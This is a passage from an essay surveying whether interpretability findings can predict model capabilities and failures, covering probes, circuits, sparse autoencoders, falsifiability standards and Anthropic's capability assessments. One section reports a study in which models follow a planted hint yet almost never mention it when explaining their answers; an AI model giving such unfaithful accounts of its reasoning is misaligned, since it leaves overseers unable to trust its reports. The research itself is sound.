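Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence also depends on the size of the shift. When the two example cities were in Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely fell, and both methods scored 0.93. When the examples came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. Confidence's score dropped to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93. This is good evidence that the internal signal can still predict failures when confidence becomes less reliable.

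The method works less well when researchers know less about the mechanism. For the exam questions, the causal account covers only how the model picks an option from a list, not the algebra or law needed to find the right one, so a model could pass the check while being wrong about the subject.

It also assumes that one mechanism accounts for most correct answers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of the same task can overlap little and transfer poorly. A model that reached the right answer through a different valid mechanism might therefore fail the check. Even a variable with a strong causal effect may predict correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues found such variables in early layers, where the model seems to compute them whether or not its final answer is right.

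Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on each new prompt to get its answer, and then once more for every old prompt the researchers paste into. They didn't try it on a 70-billion-weight model because it took too much computation. The method's advantage is that it needs no answer key, though for names and prices a few lines of code could produce one.

### Attention patterns in 270 small networks

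In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which rule a model would follow on a kind of input it had never seen. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In the training data, every acceptable string was properly nested, like `(()())`, and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like `((()`. A model could classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses.

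The two rules disagree about strings like `())(()`, which has three opening and three closing parentheses in the wrong order. All 270 models scored at least 99% on ordinary test strings, so a benchmark made of those strings would have rated them about equally. But on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 based their answers on whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis.

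Li and colleagues predicted a model's rule from how its attention heads treated ordinary strings. At the end of a string, some heads clearly separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones up to that point from the positions where they did not. The researchers predicted that a model with such a head would check nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the prediction was right for 96% of those with such a head. But only 68% of the models that mostly rejected the new strings had such a head, so its absence is weak evidence that a model just counts.

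They also compared this prediction with two others. One used general statistics about attention, such as the largest weight, and the other used only the settings chosen for training, such as the number of layers and the penalty on large weights. The scores have the same meaning as in the previous table:

| Basis of the prediction | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
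|---|---|---|
| Nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If an evaluator has already seen how similar models behave, the training settings predict a new model's failures best, and the evaluator doesn't need to look inside it. Internal signals predict failures better only when the settings are new, and they too are less accurate in that case.

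The team found a similar signal in 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move "does" to the front, but one that simply moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't". Some models had an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in ordinary sentences. Of these models, 76% handled new sentences like this one correctly, and 85% of all the models that handled them correctly had such a head.

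These heads predict behavior without necessarily causing it. When Li and colleagues ablated them in the question models, performance on the new sentences changed by less than one percentage point on average. In the parenthesis models, ablating one type of head made models follow the nesting rule more closely, which suggests that those heads worked against it. But those heads were classified by what they do on the new strings. The predictions used heads classified by what they do on ordinary strings, and ablating those tended to make models follow the rule less closely. The question models are therefore the clearer case of a signal that predicts a behavior but doesn't explain it.

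An earlier study of parenthesis models, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), warned that readable attention patterns can be misleading about how a model solves the task. Li and colleagues accept this but argue that a pattern can still be useful if it predicts what the model will do. That is reasonable, but someone has to establish the connection by testing many models. Li and colleagues could measure how hundreds of models behaved on the new inputs, and they knew both candidate rules beforehand. Someone evaluating a single large model usually has neither advantage. Because Li and colleagues knew both rules, they could also have found out which one a model follows by testing it on a few strings like `())(()`.

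### Ranking image classifiers

A more practical use is choosing among models before data from the new setting is available. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by how well they would recognize objects in an unfamiliar style. The main dataset has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Each classifier is trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth.

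For each classifier, the researchers extract one circuit per object and style, then calculate

score = average similarity of circuits for the same object − average similarity of circuits for different objects,

where each comparison is between two of the familiar styles. A classifier scores well if it recognizes dogs in much the same way in photographs and paintings, and uses a different circuit for horses.

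The ranking by circuit score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on the unfamiliar style. The correlation was 0.73 for ordinary accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles, and 0.58 to 0.66 for the better confidence-based methods that used unlabeled images in the unfamiliar style. On two larger datasets, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for the circuit score, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for ordinary accuracy.

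This is the most direct evidence so far that an internal measure can predict performance under distribution shift better than a test score. The practical gain was smaller than the correlations suggest. When cartoons were the new style, an evaluator would have had to try the top five classifiers by circuit score to find the best one, compared with the top seven by ordinary accuracy. The main comparison also omits predictions based only on a classifier's architecture and training method, which might do well given what Li and colleagues found. Banerjee and colleagues recommend using their score alongside conventional validation, not as a substitute.

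### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A competition at NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, applies the same idea to much harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which entrants predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level math problem will still succeed when the problem changes. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which AI systems solve such problems.

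Each instance has three parts: a problem *X*, a model *M* that answers it correctly, and a set of changes Δ. An entry *S* has to output

*S*(*X*, *M*, Δ) = 0 if *M* gets most of the changed versions wrong, and 1 otherwise.

The paper first describes the task as deciding whether the model will get every changed version right, but under its formula a model can fail almost half of them and still count as robust.

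To create the changed versions, mathematicians write the solution to each problem as a short program. The organizers can then change the numbers in a problem, such as the side lengths of a triangle, and recalculate the answer. They can also reword the problem, rename its variables, add typos or irrelevant facts, or remove a premise so that the problem has no solution.

The plan was for 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems, with at least eight models, which gives about 1,200 training and 240 test instances. If the test instances were independent, the standard error for an entry with 69% accuracy would be about three percentage points. It is probably larger because about eight instances share each problem.

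The organizers tested two baseline methods on a sample of the data, using one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58.4% of the time, and a classifier based on confidence signals was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across ten rounds of testing, accuracy varied by about 7.5 points for the probe and 10 for the classifier, so the results only weakly suggest that the classifier is better.

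The confidence method, from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026), measures a model's uncertainty at every token as it works through a problem, then summarizes the pattern with 30 numbers, such as the average near the start and the overall slope. Uncertainty tends to fall more steeply before correct answers. On GSM8K, the method scored 0.783 at separating right from wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.702 for an earlier method based on the model's circuits. On a set of logic puzzles, it scored 0.80 for the same model but only 0.52 to 0.67 for four other models.

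Much of this signal comes from the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, so using it requires little knowledge of the mechanism. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, separated correct from incorrect reasoning using token-level confidence, without activations or the text. The challenge allows entrants to use such signals, so a winning entry won't necessarily be a success for interpretability. The rules in the challenge paper also don't clearly exclude an entry that rewords the problem and checks whether the model's answer changes, which would be a behavioral test.

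The organizers also use behavior to decide which predictions are right, labeling a model robust or not by running it on the changed problems. They need some such standard to score the entries, but it means a perfect entry could only reproduce the results of those tests. Some of the labels may also mix different abilities. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 10% when the organizers made it unsolvable, but a model that fails to notice a missing premise may still have solved the original problem by a sound method.

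How often models fail also matters. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of change to problems from a US math competition. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of only 3% and 8%, though open-weight models were less robust. For a model that rarely fails, an evaluator could predict "robust" every time and nearly always be right, so beating 50% on a balanced test set would not be enough to show that an internal signal is useful. Failures are more common in weaker models. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that harmless rewording changed the answers of three models on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems. But the failures looked different inside each model, so a warning sign learned from one may not work for another.

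The organizers planned to publish the final leaderboard on December 1, 2026, and the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop on December 11. Final results do not appear to be public as of early December. Once they are, it would be useful to compare them with predictions based only on the model's name and the type of change, because some models and changes will produce more failures than others.

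### When a prediction is worth more than a test

If an evaluator has the new inputs and can easily grade the answers, running the model is better than predicting its failures from internal signals. It measures the capability directly and may take less computation. Entries in the AIMO challenge can use eight GPUs for up to an hour per problem, which in many cases would be enough to run the model on several changed versions of the problem.

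Predicting failures is more useful when answers take a lot of work to grade. Suppose a model has written 1,000 medical summaries, 200 of which contain an error, and a doctor has time to check 100. Checking 100 at random would catch about 20 of the bad summaries. Now suppose an internal signal flags 80% of the bad summaries and 10% of the good ones. It would flag 240, two thirds of them bad, so checking 100 of those would catch about 67. If only 20 of the 1,000 summaries were bad, the same signal would flag about 114, and 14% of those would contain an error. The signal would still help the doctor decide where to look, but it couldn't replace the doctor's judgment. The doctor would also have to check some unflagged summaries to estimate the overall error rate.

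Long tasks are another promising case. If an AI agent needs a day to finish a programming project, a reliable warning in the first hour would save most of the time spent on a failed attempt. Grünefeld and colleagues got a score of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens of a model's reasoning, almost as good as from the whole text. But they tested grade-school math problems, where the whole solution is often not much longer than 300 tokens, so it's unclear whether early warnings would work for a day-long project.

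Tests may never include the input that causes a rare failure, a problem that also motivates ARC's work on low-probability estimation. The studies in this section don't show that internal signals would help find such failures. Huang and colleagues chose changes that noticeably lowered accuracy, and their test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A signal that works under those conditions could still miss a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, or produce so many false alarms that the real failure is hard to pick out.

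The case for internal signals is strongest when inputs change in a way that nobody anticipated. An evaluator can't write a test for such a change, but a developer could monitor an internal signal while people use the model and have someone review the answers it flags. However, it is hard to know whether the signal still works after the change. The ordinary probe for prices looked excellent until the currency changed, and the researchers discovered the failure only because they had the right answers for the new prompts. To notice a similar failure, a developer would need to keep grading a sample of real answers, including ones that the signal had not flagged.

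## Standards of falsifiability and replication for internal explanations

Internal evidence can fail without warning when inputs change, so it needs standards of its own, just as test scores do. Lee and colleagues propose three. They want explanations to be:

- falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could in principle prove the explanation wrong;
- reproducible, meaning that repeated runs find the same mechanism and small changes to the set-up don't alter it;
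- predictive, meaning that the explanation implies something about behavior nobody has tested yet.

An explanation can be testable and replicate but still be wrong. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male, and a researcher finds a neuron that causes this. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might stand for "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might stand for "male". Both readings are testable, and both will hold up however often someone repeats the experiment on similar sentences. The researcher can only decide between them by testing a sentence for which they predict different results, such as one about a male nurse.

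Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, none of which meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to predict concepts that experts have labeled, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray, and then base its answer on them. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes, so claims about the model are easy to test. But the concepts rarely transfer to other tasks. A developer also has to build the model this way from the start, so the method can't explain an existing chatbot.

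At least two of these verdicts are debatable. Attention patterns did predict how small networks would treat unfamiliar strings of parentheses, so a flat "no" seems too harsh. Lee and colleagues don't argue for the "yes" for probes, and it seems too generous because probes for correct answers often transfer poorly between tasks.

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos criticized the field for preferring to build intuitions rather than state hypotheses that could fail. For instance, a heatmap meant to show which parts of an input influence a model's output may help a researcher think, but it doesn't rule out any hypotheses.

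Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must also concern the model itself, refer to real parts of it, and trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output. They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A behaviorally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, while an explanatorily faithful one also matches the model's activations layer by layer. A pocket calculator is behaviorally faithful to a model that adds perfectly, but we can't learn from it how the model adds.

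Capability evaluations usually test a whole system, including the prompt and any tools. If a mechanistic explanation is defined as covering only the network, even a perfect one would leave out part of what a benchmark score measures.

Falsifiability is also worth little if researchers can patch an explanation after every failure. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations that are hard to vary. They score an explanation by

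log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation,

and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. Consider the account of arithmetic as a bag of heuristics, which a researcher could always extend with one more heuristic. If a new heuristic makes the observed answers 3 bits more probable but takes 10 bits to state, the score falls by 7, and the researcher should leave it out.

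### Saying what was measured

Nobody can test a claim properly without knowing which quantity it is about. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. They borrow a three-level classification of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and apply it to a model's refusal of harmful requests:

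| Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| For one prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked for this prompt | It would work for other prompts |

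A probe compares p(refusal | *h*) with p(refusal), where *h* is the activation. An intervention compares p(refusal | do(*h* = *h*′)) with p(refusal), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to *h*′. If an earlier layer detects harmful requests and separately causes both *h* and the refusal, *h* can predict refusal perfectly even though changing it has no effect on refusal.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to be stronger than the evidence, for example when researchers write that a patching experiment found "the" circuit. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a paper's summary to know what the experiment established. This was a pilot study, and verbs like "encodes" may just be the field's habit, so the result doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

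A researcher can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's illness with one factor changed. The view that questions about individual cases are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too pessimistic in one respect. It's much harder to establish that the activation represented only refusal, for example.

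Interventions can also mislead about what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares them to experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream. Ablations in language models have the same problem, and later components compensate for a missing one more on some inputs than on others. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

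### Subtracting a matched control

Many interventions change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the variable under study. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes subtracting this general effect:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of a matched control.

The control should resemble the intervention as closely as possible but carry no information about the variable. For the text-to-SQL test, the model that never saw a schema in training is close to such a control. Subtracting its pass rate from the other model's leaves only 17 percentage points.

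Eftekharizadeh tested this standard on whether models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Each multiple-choice question included a hint that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. A model might still use the hint internally while explaining its answer without mentioning it, so the transcripts can't show whether it draws on the real cause.

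Three common kinds of evidence each needed a different control:

- If a few components account for most of an effect, equally important components of the same type and layer should account for less.
- If copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the output, activations from a run with a different hint should change it differently.
- If a direction in the activations reveals which option the hint named, editing along it should do more than editing along a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels.

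None of the favorable results in the first three models held up against its control. The strongest came from editing along a direction that predicted the hint with an *R*² of 0.95. These edits had a clearly larger effect than edits along a random direction with matching geometry, and many researchers would have stopped testing there. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so at most 39% could be specific to the hint.

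The fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, and changing the hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reports both problems alongside the pass and doesn't adjust the standard afterwards. A failed control means only that the experiment did not establish the claim, since the model could use the hint by a route that nobody tested.

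A weaker control can make a finding look more specific than it is. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that runs interpretability experiments by itself. In one experiment, Pythia-1B is given a prompt stating that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey, and must answer either where the final is or where James thinks it is. Removing three attention heads cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on questions about the stated belief to 100%. Removing random heads changed little, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the three heads handle belief.

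Random heads are an easy control to beat because many heads matter little to any particular task. The result could also have a simpler explanation. If the damaged model had trouble recalling facts, it might just repeat the place named in the prompt, which would be wrong for the first kind of question and right for the second. To tell whether the heads deal with beliefs or with facts in general, one would have to test the damaged model on plain factual questions that don't mention James.

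The most basic control is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board internally passed this test, but Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which automatic descriptions of features could score highly even on random structure. A high score for such descriptions is therefore weak evidence until researchers compare it with the score for an untrained network.

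### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An explanation that passes its controls may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They looked for explanations in two ways.

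In the first, they started from circuits:

1. They took each part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, deleted everything else and tested what was left. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.
2. They tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. With a cutoff of 0.5 between "off" and "on", the neuron is an OR gate. With a cutoff of 1.5, it is an AND gate.
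3. They kept every combination of readings that was consistent through the whole circuit. There were about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

In the second approach, Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They searched the network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values, then tested each match by swapping those values between runs and checking that the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

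The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR is an extreme case because its only four possible inputs give researchers very little to test an explanation against. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model handles far more inputs, which may reduce the number further, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why.

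The original 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, since the whole network has only nine units, counting inputs and outputs. Under all 45,543 readings, the network can compute XOR, so an evaluator interested only in XOR's four inputs doesn't need to choose one reading. The choice matters when the explanations predict different untested behavior, such as what the network does with an input of 0.5.

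### Maps that fit any algorithm

Another weakness of the swapping test is that it can match almost any network to any algorithm if researchers search for the intermediate values without restrictions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for addition uses a "carry". The sum 27 + 35 needs one and 23 + 34 does not. If we force the algorithm to use the carry from the first sum while it works on the second, it should output 67 instead of 57. To test whether a network does the same, a researcher would:

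1. choose a layer and run the network on both sums to get two sets of activations;
2. apply a reversible map φ that rewrites each set as new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent the carry;
3. replace the carry coordinates for 23 + 34 with those for 27 + 35;
4. use the inverse map φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into ordinary activations, then let the network finish and see whether it outputs 67.

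Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Researchers normally train φ to maximize it.

A linear φ can do little more than pick out directions that already exist in the activations, but a φ that can be any reversible function can do much more. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that suitable activations at each layer can produce any output. Roughly, φ can then identify the input from its activations, compute the carry itself, and choose new activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The test therefore succeeds whether or not the network implements the algorithm, because φ implements it.

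Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice on the task in which a model has to name the other of two people. With flexible maps, they matched the algorithm to language models with random weights at 100% accuracy. They also matched it to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. An evaluator who relied on this score would credit both kinds of model with a capability they lack.

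Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the problem, but a linear map could miss mechanisms that rely on information stored nonlinearly. Some information probably is stored that way, and Sutter and colleagues cite the helix that represents numbers in language models as one example. A more flexible map could appear to show a mechanism that the model doesn't have, and they see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

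They also found that simpler maps become sufficient for a perfect score as a language model trains, which suggests a partial remedy. A researcher could report how complex a map the trained model and an untrained copy each need, and treat only the difference as evidence. That difference would measure something training added to the model, though it wouldn't prove that the algorithm is the right one.

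### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to the non-uniqueness of explanations. The most permissive is to accept any explanation that lets researchers predict or control the model's behavior, without asking which one is true. Another is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation, and a circuit with one extra neuron isn't obviously false. A stricter rule would require researchers to account for the components they left out, for instance by showing that those components don't affect the behavior. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

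Joshi and colleagues suggest working out which explanations fit the evidence equally well and claiming only what they have in common. This suits capability claims well. If all of these explanations imply that a model can add three-digit numbers, an evaluator can accept that conclusion without knowing which explanation is right. If they predict different results for some sums, the evaluator knows to test those sums next.

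Better data can also help separate explanations. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If the sentiment always changes together with the topic, no amount of training will separate the two. The researcher needs some pairs in which only the sentiment changes, just as the translation researcher needed an example with a male nurse.

Nanda and others have defended the relaxed response as "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by their performance on useful test tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere, and point out that probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed under distribution shift. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to their own approach if the assumptions behind that approach don't hold for a real model. Both approaches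 require testing the model on inputs unlike those used to produce the explanation.

### Repeating the results

Replication should be easier for neural networks than for brains. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone with the weights can observe every activation exactly and repeat an experiment perfectly. Getting the same number twice is therefore a weak test. It is more useful to test whether the result holds when researchers vary choices that shouldn't affect it.

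Sparse autoencoders often fail this test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. With about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, for example, only about 30% of features appeared under both seeds.

The training objective helps to explain this. In its standard form, a sparse autoencoder minimizes

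(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations),

where λ sets how strongly training favors sparsity. Joshi and colleagues note that quite different sets of features can do about equally well on such an objective. One autoencoder might learn separate features for speech and music, while another learns two features that each respond to a mixture.

Missing features are hard for an evaluator to interpret. If an autoencoder has no feature for some dangerous topic, training with a different seed might have produced one. Coarser structure may be more stable. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work in which individual features changed between seeds but the groups of directions they covered were reproducible. A claim about such a group would be less specific than a claim about one feature, but more likely to replicate.

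Whether an explanation replicates depends on the data as well as the random seed. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. Researchers who give a feature a label like "refusal" should therefore describe the text they tested it on.

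Independent replications remain less common than new findings. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire reproduced Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, which replaces parts of a model with a more readable imitation and follows the connections between features. Goodfire tested it on GPT-2, a small open model, using a task whose mechanism researchers already knew. This is a good way to check the method, but it can't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders would need that model's weights to repeat the work, and they don't have them.

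Shared tests make it easier to compare methods. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, covers four tasks and five models. One part scores methods on finding the components that matter for a task, and the other on finding where a model stores an intermediate value. In the second part, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw neurons. The best method used labels for the intermediate value to learn a linear map. As with other benchmarks, a method that does well on MIB's four known tasks may not do well on a fifth.

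AI systems may soon make replication much easier. Wang and colleagues gave their system the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had it design and run its own experiments. Three human experts scored the work between 83% and 92% on data use, design, execution and analysis. These scores were about 9 to 13 points higher than those of Claude Code, a general programming agent, on the same claims.

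These scores rate the quality of the work, not the share of claims that held up, so a reproduction could contradict the original paper and still score well if it explained the difference plausibly. A competing system often ran out of its budget because of missing software or unusual file layouts, and those failures are no evidence against the claims it was testing. On safety papers, the human experts gave Wang and colleagues' system only 67%, below its average.

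### Whether internal findings need behavior

All these standards assume that internal evidence could be good enough if researchers were more careful. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that a lack of care is the main problem. They argue that researchers should begin with what a system does in many different situations, because internal findings alone leave too many interpretations open.

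Friedman and Duede directly challenge the claim that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting truth, or it might be detecting what most experts believe, since the two labels would nearly always agree. Philosophers also distinguish believing something from accepting it for the purpose of a task. We can tell which a person is doing by changing the evidence or the stakes and watching how they act. Friedman and Duede think current probes are far too coarse to replace this kind of behavioral test.

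Researchers who study a language model with only one kind of prompt may miss some of its mechanisms, as neuroscientists once did with electric fish. These fish produce electric fields to find objects in the dark, and change their signal when another fish's field interferes. Researchers first studied this response with signals that covered the fish's whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realized that such signals mostly resemble communication, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

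The objection seems even stronger for capabilities than for beliefs. If an explanation implied that a model could add, but the model got most sums wrong under the stated conditions, we would accept the test results and reject the explanation.

The accuracy proofs and ARC's estimate for its 10-weight model are the best reply. The objection about truth and expert opinion doesn't apply to them, because neither depends on interpreting what a neuron "means".

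But proofs and estimates both begin with a definition of a correct answer and a description of the inputs, which are facts about behavior. They can remove the need to observe a model's behavior, but not the need to specify which behavior matters. Friedman and Duede list what someone would have to vary for a language model, including its instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available and the earlier conversation. No proof covers such a range for any model people use, so for now evaluators have to observe behavior as well as define it.

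Friedman and Duede say mechanistic work may produce important results but will not play the largest role. Their position allows an internal explanation to serve as evidence of capability, provided it meets conditions at least as strict as those for a good benchmark.

### A checklist for capability claims

Suppose a developer claims, on the basis of a model's internals, that it can add any two three-digit numbers. Before an evaluator accepts this in place of a test, the developer should be able to do the following:

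1. State the capability precisely. For example, the model gives the correct sum for at least 95% of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, with a given prompt and no tools.
2. Name the quantity that each experiment measured, and claim no more than it supports. A successful probe, for example, is not enough to claim that the model uses the carry.
3. Fix the layer, the prompts and the threshold for success before looking at the final test data, and use that data once. Eftekharizadeh follows this rule because a researcher who keeps changing the method until something works will eventually find something.
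4. Subtract the effect of matched controls, including a direction fitted to scrambled labels, and report whether the real and control edits were the same size.
5. Apply the whole procedure to an untrained network and to a trained model that can't add. If either passes, the procedure doesn't detect addition.
6. Search for other explanations that fit equally well. If they disagree about some sums, test the model on those sums.
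7. Account for what the explanation leaves out. The helix formula, for example, leaves out too much of what GPT-J's neurons do to support a claim of 95% accuracy by itself.
8. Show that the result survives new random seeds, reworded prompts and different data, and give an outside team enough access to the weights to repeat it.
9. Show that the explanation still applies to the complete system that people will use, including its instructions and software.
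10. Predict the model's accuracy on several new groups of sums before anyone runs them, such as sums with no carries, one carry and two carries. These predictions should be more accurate than ones based on the model's ordinary test scores and its confidence. If they aren't, the explanation may still be correct, but the evaluator would learn more from running the sums.

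## How developers and outside evaluators use internal evidence

At the end of 2026, Anthropic judges what its models can do mainly from their performance on tasks and the opinions of experts who have worked with them. It uses internal evidence to check whether a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere.

### How Anthropic judges dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The company publishes a system card with each new model to explain which thresholds the model crosses. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses evidence from automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and assessments by outside organizations.

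A model crosses the lower of two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Experts also rated its help in developing dangerous scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating from biologists was 2, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time.

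Anthropic treats the model as having the lower capability, though it says it's hard to be fully confident. Anthropic concluded that the model lacks the higher capability because the model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. Some of the figures the model gave the experts turned out to be guesses. An internal signal that the model is guessing might help here, but Anthropic based its conclusion on mistakes that people found by reading the model's answers.

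These tests have some of the same faults as ordinary benchmarks. When Anthropic updated its version of the test with images, two older models swapped places, with Claude Opus 5 falling from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rising from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic plans to drop another test, on designing DNA, partly because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept designs that wouldn't. Looking inside the model can't fix a faulty grader, just as it can't fix the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

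The test set-up also affects scores. The model's refusals lowered its scores on some tests, so Anthropic ran those tests on an earlier version without the safeguards. Anthropic did not need internal evidence to do this.

The threshold for automating AI research depends less on test scores. Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress, and whether the model is close to replacing its researchers. It answered no to both for Mythos 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's decision that the next model, Mythos 5.2, doesn't cross the threshold either. He cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9 and perhaps as much as 3. A dispute about how fast a company works would be hard to settle by examining a network's activations.

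Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data without making clear what result would have triggered the higher biology threshold. Internal evidence would have the same problem. Even with a complete explanation of how a model designs experiments, someone would have to decide how much of that ability should trigger the threshold.

Analyses of the model's internals take up about four of the card's more than 200 pages. They appear in the alignment section, in the discussion of the assessment's reliability.

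### Predicting text as a measure of capability

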